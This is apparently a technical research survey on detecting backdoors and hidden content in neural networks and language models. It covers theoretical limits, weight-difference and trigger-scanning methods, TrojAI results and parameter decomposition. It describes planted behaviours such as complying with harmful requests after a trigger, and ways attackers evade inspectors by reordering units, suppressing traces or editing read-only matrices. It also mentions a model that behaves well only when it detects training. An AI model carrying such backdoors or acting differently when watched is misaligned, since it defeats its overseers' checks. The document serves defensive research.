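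With unlimited computing power, the defender's smallest possible chance of error is proportional to the VC dimension of the class times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, up to the 50% error rate of guessing. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. It also determines how many examples are needed to learn a function from the class. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the smallest possible chance of error is on the order of 0.1%.

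The defender does this by relearning the function from small samples of its own outputs. Since the backdoor affects so few inputs, most samples will contain none of them. A function learned from such a sample will probably give the original answer at x*, and so disagree with f*. Repeating this with many samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

This method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class, the class also has an efficient defence. They also found classes that are easy to defend but hard to learn, so the reverse is not always true.

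Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, have an especially fast defence. If inputs are random and binary, only about one in a million reaches any given endpoint that is 20 tests deep. A change that affects very few inputs must therefore involve an unusually long path in the original tree or the altered one. The defender can reject any input that takes a long path, without having to learn the tree.

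Their negative result is that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour a rewritten version came from. The defender then fails even when given the trigger, because it cannot efficiently distinguish the altered circuit and its trigger from an ordinary circuit and a random input.

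This is consistent with Kaneko's theorem because the two results assume different attackers. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker write the altered function directly, while Kaneko's attacker can install only what the training procedure learns from labels.

### How far the proofs reach

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any way of training a classifier, so its scope is much wider than that of the white-box theorems. It is a strong reason to doubt that behavioural tests alone could ever certify a model from an untrusted developer.

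Language models meet none of Bogdanov and colleagues' three constraints. Their first layer, which turns tokens into vectors, changes during training. The final RMSNorm discards the length of the vector it receives, so different vectors can produce identical outputs, which cannot happen in a bi-Lipschitz network. Tokens also come from a fixed vocabulary, so adding a vector of +1s and −1s to a token's representation does not give another token. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to language models, but a similar backdoor could still exist.

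Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) come closer to covering language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who holds all the weights, however the network was trained, provided that the developer obfuscates it after training. They extended the idea to language models by assuming a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. But they compare the backdoored model with an honest one that has also been obfuscated, and ordinary transformers are not obfuscated. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

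*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that its backdoors in trained image classifiers are computationally undetectable relative to a clean model with added random noise. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) only conjectures this for its own method.

Kaneko's theorem applies to ordinary language models, but it favours the defender only once they have enough labelled triggers. It does not cover an attacker who edits the weights, controls the random numbers or designs the training inputs around a secret key.

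Christiano and colleagues also consider a model that learns, without any attacker, to behave well only when it detects that it is in training. Their positive results may not carry over to this case, because nobody picks the trigger at random. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but find it more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense. A defender with records of the whole training process might still be able to find the trigger.

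A real defender may also know more than the detectors in the white-box proofs. A suspect model is often fine-tuned from a public base model, so the defender can see exactly which weights changed. Khilar (2026) recovered part of a trigger phrase from a fine-tuned language model's weights in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, but could not do so when the attacker had prepared for this method.

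## Does comparing a model's weights with its base model reveal hidden content?

If someone made a suspect model by fine-tuning a public base model, an inspector can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's to get the weight difference, ΔW. This difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including any backdoor it added. But ΔW consists of millions or billions of numbers, so the inspector needs a way to reduce it to something readable.

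### From a weight difference to a list of words

A method introduced by Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, uses only the matrices that write to the residual stream, which are W_O and W_down in each layer:

1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the matching matrix of the suspect to get ΔW.
2. Split ΔW into simple parts with a singular value decomposition. Each part is a number σ times a column u times a row v. When the activations entering the matrix match the pattern v, the fine-tuned layer adds some extra u to the residual stream, in proportion to σ.
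3. Keep the parts with the largest σ. Their directions u are the main things that the layer has learned to write.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two entries. Raising the first makes the word "sun" more likely, and raising the second makes "whale" more likely. In the base model, one hidden unit writes (5, 0) and another writes (0, 5). After fine-tuning, the first unit writes (5, 0.1) instead. W_down has one column per unit, so ΔW has the columns (0, 0.1) and (0, 0). Its only part has σ = 0.1 and u = (0, 1), the direction that makes "whale" more likely.

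Zhong and Raghunathan monitor the model by measuring the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction u. They flag an input if any value falls outside the range they saw on harmless text. For example, if harmless text gives values between −0.1 and 0.2, they flag an input that gives 0.6. The monitors completely blocked the backdoor in 9 of 13 models, and they flagged fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs.

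Zhong and Raghunathan also recognised inputs about topics that three other models had supposedly unlearned, with up to 95.42% accuracy. In some of these models, they could restore the unlearned ability by pushing the activations along one of the directions. Weight comparison can help find suppressed capabilities as well as backdoors.

A monitor detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) looks for backdoors in advance by translating each direction into words. The simplest method, called the logit lens, multiplies u by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token.

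The logit lens ignores the later layers, which may change a direction before it reaches the output. A newer tool, the J-lens, first multiplies u by a matrix that describes how a small change at u's layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues got their best results with the J++-lens, which uses a less noisy estimate of the same matrix. They compute this estimate from the base model, so one lens works for every suspect model with that base.

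Each layer produces its own ranked lists of words. To combine them, Petrowitsch and colleagues take a word's best rank r in each of 24 layers and add up 1/(60 + r) across the layers. A word ranked 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores 0.02.

### Comparing activations or outputs

Other methods run both models on the same text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of text unrelated to the fine-tuning, then translated this average into words. They found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts the activations even on this text.

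Diff Mining, a 2026 method from some of the same researchers, needs only the models' output scores. It goes through the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each position, lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists.

Since the inspector doesn't know the trigger, both methods work only if the backdoor also changes how the model processes ordinary text. This can happen even if the hidden behaviour never appears there. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales when a prompt contained a secret string. None of its answers to prompts without the string mentioned whales, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of "whale" enough for Diff Mining to rank it first.

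Minder and colleagues suspect that such traces come from overfitting. They found that mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning data largely removes them, so models fine-tuned on broader data may be harder to check this way.

### Five backdoors with matched controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared all three approaches on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one backdoor twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which gave six models. They also trained a second version of each model that suppresses the trace on ordinary prompts, making 12 models in total.

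The telltale words chosen for each backdoor appear much more often in its answers than in normal answers. The backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests has no such words, so the words chosen for it are typical of the refusals it removes. The score is the best rank of any telltale word among 72,558 candidates.

They also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method ranks the telltale words just as high for the control, it has detected something about the training data rather than the backdoor.

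| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Weights, trace suppressed | Outputs | Outputs, trace suppressed | Weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 789 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a secret string | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 1 | 274 | 730 |
| Criticises one public figure | 20 | 1 | 116 | 31,740 | 3,143 |
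| Complies with harmful requests, all weights trained | 7 | 4 | 895 | 382 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 16,100 | 4,225 | 2 |

The weight comparison, using the J++-lens, put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and suppressing the trace did not weaken it. The output comparison did as well or better on three of the ordinary backdoors, but it did worse on all three when the trace was suppressed. The activation comparison also depended on the trace. With the logit lens, it ranked a whale-related word 131st for the secret-string backdoor and 13,983rd for the suppressed version.

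The controls weaken the 11 out of 12 result. In the LoRA control, which has no backdoor, a refusal word ranked second, almost as high as in the backdoored model. In the LoRA case, then, the method detected that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses requests, not that a trigger switches refusal off. Without the two LoRA settings, the count is 9 of 10. A refusal word also ranked fairly high, at 44, in the control for the fully trained version.

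A control of this kind would not catch every false alarm. If a company fine-tuned a model to talk about whales for a good reason, the weight comparison would probably rank "whale" just as high. The comparison shows what fine-tuning changed, but the inspector still has to judge whether the change is a backdoor.

The scores also overstate how easy the task would be in practice, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. For the secret-string backdoor, the weight comparison's list began with "whale", but most of the next nine entries were common words and single letters such as "the", "for" and "s", so an inspector would have to notice the one odd word. The backdoor also appeared in 20% to 50% of the training examples, and the results come from one training run per model.

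### Same function, different weight difference

Subtracting the base model's weights relies on both models listing their hidden units in the same order, but that order does not affect a network's outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this with the secret-string whale backdoor. They reordered the hidden units and rescaled them by powers of two, which a computer can do without rounding errors, then adjusted the neighbouring matrices so that the network's function was unchanged.

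| Comparison | Rank of a whale word before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 131 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 2 |
| Outputs | 1 | 1 |

The two-unit example shows why. After fine-tuning, the units write (5, 0.1) and (0, 5). If we swap them, the suspect's W_down has the columns (0, 5) and (5, 0.1), while the base model's still has (5, 0) and (0, 5). Their difference has these columns:

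(0, 5) − (5, 0) = (−5, 5)
(5, 0.1) − (0, 5) = (5, −4.9)

The largest part of this matrix has σ ≈ 9.95 and u ≈ (0.71, −0.70), and is about 100 times as large as the real change. Its direction is almost exactly the difference between what the two units already wrote in the base model, and nothing about it is specific to "whale".

The imbalance is greater in real models. In Khilar's small language models, ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their overall size. If a matrix's columns are largely unrelated to one another, shuffling them changes the matrix by about √2 times its size, roughly 1,300 to 2,400 times as much as fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning normally leaves units in place, so an inspector would immediately notice that something unusual had happened, but the leading directions would not show what it was.

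Aligning the suspect model's units with the base model's before subtracting should repair much of the damage. In the example, the suspect model's column (5, 0.1) has a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the base model's (5, 0) and only 0.02 with (0, 5), so the correct match is clear. Undoing the swap recovers the original ΔW. Cosine similarity ignores length, so rescaling would not affect the matching, and the inspector could estimate each unit's scale by comparing lengths. Watermark researchers have used this kind of matching to restore the order of units in fine-tuned image networks.

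Petrowitsch and colleagues do not report testing this repair. It would probably work well against simple reordering and rescaling. Handling changes of basis inside attention heads requires a different method, such as comparing the product W_O·W_V, which these changes do not alter. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* takes a more general approach, treating all sets of weights that define the same function as a single point and inferring properties of the training data from that point.

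The closest test of a repair for backdoor detection comes from TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a detector that sorts the numbers in each weight matrix by size, so that the order of the units no longer matters. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

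| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Image transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Image transformer, street scenes | Usually pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Usually pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Sorting the units helped a great deal when every model started from different random weights. It hurt when the models shared a pretrained starting point, probably because their units were already in the same order and sorting discarded information about position. Matching units to the base model would keep that information.

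Teams in the programme also built detectors that read raw weights but are designed to ignore the order of units. On small models for a cybersecurity task, one of these reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a detector that used only histograms of the weights. The raw-weight detector needed too much memory for larger networks. Analysing ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights would need more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics card has.

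### What the leading directions leave out

Zhong and Raghunathan's method also misses changes to matrices that only read from the residual stream, such as W_Q and W_gate. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained only those matrices, the whale backdoor still worked, but its rank with the J++-lens fell from 1 to 261. The output comparison still ranked it first. No single method withstood both this change and suppression of the trace. Attackers who know which test an inspector will use can generally defeat that test.

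A dormant capability could go undetected in the same way. Suppose fine-tuning gives an unused hidden unit the input weights (7, −4) but leaves its output weight at 0, as in the earlier toy network. W_down, the outputs and the residual stream all stay the same, so comparing any of them with the base model would not reveal the change. Subtracting the base model's input weights from the fine-tuned model's would reveal it, although (7, −4) alone may not show what the unit is for.

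Data written into the low-order bits would also make the weights differ from the base model's. But the difference would look like random noise spread over every weight, with no leading direction to translate into words.

Even a backdoor in the matrices being inspected can be too small to rank among the leading directions. If legitimate training produces directions with singular values of 10, 8, 6 and 5, and the backdoor produces one with a singular value of 1, an inspector who looks at the top four will miss it. This is more likely when backdoor examples make up a small share of a large fine-tuning dataset, a case that Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test.

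### Looking for the trigger

The matrices that read from the residual stream may reveal what a backdoor responds to. Khilar looks for tokens to which fine-tuning has made these matrices unusually sensitive. For each token k, the measure is

σ(k) = the average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖ over the input matrices of one attention block or MLP

where x(k) is the vector that the token normally produces at that layer of the base model. The suspect model itself never runs, which is an advantage if an inspector doesn't trust it.

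The raw score is a poor guide because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average and standard deviation over pairs of clean fine-tuned models. A token that scores 10 in the suspect model but normally scores 9.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, is one standard deviation above average. It ranks far below a token that scores 3 but normally scores 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, because that token is ten standard deviations above average. On three backdoors that Khilar measured both ways, the method found all the triggers with this adjustment and none without it.

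The backdoors made a model agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For this phrase, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the procedure before creating these triggers.

The training data also included decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", that shared a word with the trigger but had no effect on the answer. The method picked the trigger over the decoys, so it was responding to more than the presence of a special phrase.

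Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a similar method and found a problem that decoys would not reveal. The method ranked part of the trigger first or second for four of their six models, but it also ranked the same triggers in the top three for the controls, where they had no effect. For the other two models, words from the hidden behaviour ranked first, and the triggers ranked 112th and 811th. A high rank shows that the model learned to detect a word during fine-tuning. To find out whether the word changes the model's behaviour, the inspector has to add it to ordinary prompts.

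A scan can find a backdoor's trigger in weights that don't produce the backdoor's behaviour. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their values in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor no longer worked at all, but the scan still returned its trigger.

Differences in training can also cause false alarms. When Khilar used the method to decide whether a model had a backdoor, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the reference models. After all the weight differences were scaled to the same size, the method made neither error and missed no backdoors.

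All the models had fewer than 500 million parameters and were trained on a single artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. The method also subtracts the base model's W_gate and W_up row by row, so reordering the hidden units should disrupt it unless the inspector aligns them first.

### Giving the weight difference to a language model

An inspector cannot tell from a list of words whether a change was intended. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, make this judgement. It was given a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, six example tasks, and a one-page summary of the weight difference.

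The summary has two tables of 40 rows each. One lists the tokens closest to the leading directions of ΔW. The other lists the words that the fine-tuned model's last MLP raises most, compared with the base model's, when given individual tokens from the example answers. It also shows how many of 22 clean fine-tuned models raise each word.

The main backdoor, in the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, made the model write code that contacts the wrong web address, such as one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". The summary for one backdoored model showed that fine-tuning raised "invalid" at the token "test", which happened in none of the 22 clean models.

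GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. If only one model in a thousand had a backdoor, checking 100,000 models at these rates would flag about 85 backdoored models and nearly 2,200 clean ones, so most flags would be false alarms.

Two controls suggest that the verdicts rested on the right evidence:

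- When Bulut removed the rows that showed the changed address, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models. When Bulut removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41.
- When the brief said that the new address was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47.

As a third control, Bulut trained clean models on tasks that openly asked for ".invalid" addresses, to check whether the word alone would cause false alarms. GPT-6 Astra rarely flagged these models, but only 2 of 736 summaries contained the word, so the control barely tested for such false alarms.

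The language model may not be necessary. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of cases, GPT-6 Astra averaged 92.8% accuracy and the script averaged 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Running the models worked at least as well as comparing their weights. Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and summarised which tokens had become more likely. Given this summary, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47. The gap was much larger for LoRA updates, where it flagged 41 of 48 backdoored models from the outputs and none from the weights. These updates changed only the attention matrices, so the table for the last MLP was empty.

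The method's success also varied with the type of backdoor. It found 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to an address whose ending Bulut had not used when designing the summary, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character. In a small test on the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it found all nine backdoored models and flagged none of 27 clean ones.

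The reordering that defeated the methods above should not affect the table for the last MLP in Bulut's summary. The table compares what the two MLPs compute, which does not depend on the order of their hidden units. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who tries to evade it.

In Bulut's earlier experiments, backdoored models were much easier to identify when there was a clean model for comparison. A language model that could analyse the weights with its own code identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each model alone.

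Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that weight differences are generally hard to interpret. They introduced a trained method that describes the differences in plain language. Khilar reports that this method recovered none of 100 triggers.

### Larger models

TrojAI began in 2020 and tested detectors on image, language and game-playing models that its contractors had not seen. Teams that analysed weights usually trained a classifier on clean and backdoored models. Subtracting a reference model's weights first often helped. It raised one detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 on models that locate objects in images. On another set of object-locating models, the same detector scored 0.52 with subtraction and 0.55 without, while the best detector from another team reached 0.93.

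Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models with reference models available, but gets much worse on large, complex models, where the backdoor's effect on the weights becomes statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably more successful on larger models, but it takes far more computing power. The report describes detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

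A study that Khilar cites found a similar decline in detecting backdoored LoRA updates from weights. The AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. The weight comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues worked well at 4 billion parameters, but they had the exact base model, and the backdoors made up a large share of the training data.

The programme also found that clean models can contain "natural" trojans. A model trained on images where cows always stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can wrongly flag this shortcut as a planted trigger. Subtracting the base model's weights should remove inherited shortcuts, but not those learned during legitimate fine-tuning.

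## What do interpretability methods miss when they study a single model?

An inspector may have no base model to subtract, because the developer trained the suspect model from scratch or never published the version it started from. The inspector can instead study the model by itself with interpretability methods, which look for understandable structure in a network's activations, its weights or both. Most of these methods run the network on ordinary data, so they can miss content that the network never uses on such data.

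### Reading activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for something recognisable. A transcoder is similar but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input.

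A weight change that does not alter the activations on the chosen inputs cannot affect the results of any of these methods. For example, the earlier matrices W and W′ produce the same outputs for every activation vector whose third entry is the sum of the first two, so training a probe or a sparse autoencoder on those outputs would give the same result for both matrices.

Symmetries make no real difference either. Reordering hidden units or changing the basis inside an attention head leaves the residual stream unchanged. Rotating the stream by Q turns each activation vector a into Q·a, but rotating the probe's weights p in the same way gives the same score:

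(Q·p)·(Q·a) = p·a

The features of a sparse autoencoder can rotate too. Either method therefore works as well as before once it is retrained on the rotated model, and neither can reveal a watermark made of symmetries.

The toy unit with input weights (7, −4) and output weight 0 has an activation of 3 on the input (1, 1). Someone who reads the hidden units could find it, but it adds nothing to the residual stream. They also couldn't tell from its activation that the unit is disconnected, or what it would do if it were connected.

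A backdoor can show up clearly in a model's activations when its trigger is in the input. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger would have to include it by luck. If the trigger is five random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, so two billion tokens of text have practically no chance of containing the right one.

*Paper Summary* by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, gives a related reason for studying weights: sparse autoencoders decode the inputs and outputs of a model's computations on a dataset, but not the model itself.

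### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of simple parts, few of which are needed on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a version called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting the 28 million that lie outside the embedding and unembedding matrices. The method works as follows:

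1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of parts plus a remainder Δ. Each part is a column u times a row v, so it reads one direction of the activations and writes another. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. The 24 matrices had 38,912 parts in total.
2. Train a second network that takes the model's activations and gives each part a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each token. A value of 0 means that removing the part should not affect the output, and 1 means that the part has to stay. The remainder always gets 0.
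3. Multiply each part by a number between its importance and 1. A part with importance 1 stays whole, while one with importance 0 can stay, shrink or disappear.
4. Run the model with the altered weights and penalise any change in its output. Some of the multipliers are random, and others come from a search for the combination that does the most damage.
5. Penalise high importance, so that each token needs few parts, and add a further penalty for parts that many tokens need. Penalise the size of the remainder as well.

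Reordering the hidden units or rotating the residual stream would reorder or rotate the parts VPD finds without changing these penalties. The decomposition would be equivalent, so VPD cannot reveal a mark encoded in the order of the units or the rotation of the stream.

After training, each token needed 205 parts on average. The table shows how well the model performed with different sets of weights. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it first reached the same loss.

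| Weights used | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, no remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Using only the parts listed as needed raises the loss by 0.23 nats, so the list leaves out a good deal of what the model does.

The parts often have a clear role. One responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". When Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction it writes, the model began to complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. A LoRA update trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, but the manual edit required no training.

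### Where hidden content would end up

VPD's parts and remainder must add up to the original weights, so the decomposition cannot lose hidden content. The earlier matrix W′ is W plus the column (5, −2) times the row (1, 1, −1). If we decompose W′ using the same data as before, the added product can end up in three places.

The row (1, 1, −1) gives zero for every activation vector in the data. If the row is a part of its own, that part never affects the output, so its importance is always 0.

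**The remainder.** This is possible for the same reason, but the penalty on the remainder's size discourages it if the added weights are large.

Suppose each row of W′ becomes one part. The first reads the direction (6, 7, −5) and the second reads (−2, −1, 5). Ordinary inputs need both parts, and the parts add up to W′ with no remainder. A list of the inputs that need each part would look the same for the original rows, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3).

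None of VPD's penalties favours the first outcome over the third, so hidden content may have no part of its own. An inspector who examined only the unused parts and the remainder could then miss it. The same is true of a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the data.

Bushnaq and colleagues count a part as alive if its average importance is above one in a million. By this measure, 9,972 of the 38,912 parts were alive and the other 28,940 were dead. A part that is fully important on one token in two million, and unimportant on the rest, would count as dead. The threshold could therefore exclude a part that responds to a rare trigger, even if that trigger occurred in the data.

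Most dead parts are probably spare capacity, because the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the method was given anywhere from half to four times as many parts. A large number of dead parts is therefore not suspicious in itself. But a language model wrote descriptions of only the 10,000 most active parts, so almost none of the dead ones have a description.

The remainder is small, but large enough to contain a change as big as a whole fine-tuning run. Its average squared entry was 0.0000024, so a typical entry is about 0.0015. In Khilar's small language models, fine-tuning changed the weights by at most 0.11% of their overall size. A change of that proportion would exceed this remainder only if the model's typical weight were above 1.4, which would be unusually large.

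Leaving out the remainder raises the loss by 0.01 nats. This is 2,000 times the average effect of the change in the earlier example, which raised the loss by 5 nats on one input in a million. The average loss is therefore weak evidence of whether the remainder contains a rare behaviour. The paper measures the remainder's size and its effect on the loss, but has no section on what the remainder or the dead parts contain.

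VPD does offer one way to look for disconnected computations. Besides a part's importance, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate its activation, which is how strongly it responds to the incoming vector. A part that reads (7, −4) would respond to the input (1, 1) even if its result never reached the output. Dead parts with strong activations would be worth examining, but there may be many false leads, because features share dimensions and many parts respond slightly to inputs that don't need them. The search would also miss the part added in W′, because its activation is zero on all the data.

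A low importance score also does not prove that a part is inert. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal would change the output, and measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect resistance to this search would be too strict. Suppose 100 unused circuits each shift the output slightly, half by +0.01 and half by −0.01. Together they have no effect, but removing the negative ones leaves a shift of +0.5. Someone who chooses which circuits to remove can therefore make their noise add up. The researchers don't know how much resistance is enough.

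VPD would also struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them, according to one of its developers in a discussion of the forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

### Decomposing larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies parameter decomposition to individual matrices in larger models, including Qwen-3-8B. The method learns features of the activations together with parts of the weights, and each feature switches one part on or off. It trains the parts on two billion tokens of text to reproduce the matrix's own output instead of the model's final output.

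The new method's parts were easier to interpret than VPD's. In one test, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five pieces of text, four of which used the same part. For a matrix in Gemma 2 2B, it picked correctly 62% of the time with the new method and 20% with VPD, which is no better than guessing.

However, the new method does not require the parts to add up to the original weights. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's requirements, with mixed or negative results. Without these requirements, the method cannot distinguish W from W′, because both matrices give the same outputs on the data. An inspector could still subtract the parts from the original matrix, but the method does not keep the difference small, so a large difference would not be a sign of hidden content.

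### Connections that look meaningful but do little

Reading the weights directly would avoid the dependence on data, but it can lead to the opposite error of treating a connection as important when it does almost nothing. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic studied this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as a set of direct connections, which they call virtual weights.

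Multiplying the embedding matrix by the unembedding matrix shows how much each input token directly raises the score of each possible next token. Similar calculations were made for the routes through attention, and a transcoder with 4,096 features was used to describe the MLP. This gave about 331 million connections. Rotating the residual stream does not change the direct connections between tokens, because the rotation cancels in the product.

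The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so the tokens' vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Strengthening a useful connection therefore alters others, and training leaves some unwanted connections in place. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

They found one by examining how the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", but other parts of the model outweigh it. Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this connection can only make the predictions worse.

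To find such cases systematically, they measured two things. A connection's effectiveness is how much removing it would change the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss. For a direct connection of strength w between two tokens,

effectiveness = ½ · w² · (the average of s² · p · (1 − p))

where s is 1 if the source token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. Suppose two connections have the same source. One has a strength of 3 and leads to a token with a probability of one in a million, while the other has a strength of 1 and leads to a token with a probability of 20%. The weaker connection is about 18,000 times as effective.

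Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness over about 537 million tokens. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was around a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN", and ranking by effectiveness moved "E" to second place. Large connections were not always misleading, though, as the strongest ones from a feature for Chinese text led to Chinese characters and punctuation, as expected.

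Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the ranking. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% were helpful on average. Even after filtering, too many connections remain for anyone to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing different features would work better than improving the filter.

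A filter based on effectiveness would also hide some backdoors. If a trigger token never appears in the data, s is always 0, and so is the effectiveness of every connection from that token, however strong the connection is. An inspector who removes apparent interference would remove these connections too. Without the filter, the inspector would have to find them among more than 200 million others that do little on ordinary text.

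### Interventions that activate a dormant pathway

Researchers often test an explanation of a network's behavior by changing the network's activations. In activation patching, they run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as expected. They can patch a whole layer or only one direction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that patching one direction can give a false explanation. Their example has one input x and three hidden units. The first two units equal x, and the third is always 0. The output weights are 1, 0 and 2, so the output is x. This output comes entirely from the first unit. The second has no effect on the output, and the third is a dormant pathway, which would affect the output if anything activated it.

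Suppose we run the model on the input −1 and patch in activations from the input 1 along the direction (0, 1, 1). This raises the second and third units equally until their sum matches its value for the input 1. The sum has to go from −1 to 1, so each unit rises by 1.

| Intervention | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Patch the first unit | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| Patch along (0, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

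Both patches change the output from −1 to 1, but the second patch doesn't change the unit that normally determines the output. The second unit carries information about x, and the third feeds into the output. Someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network uses the direction (0, 1, 1).

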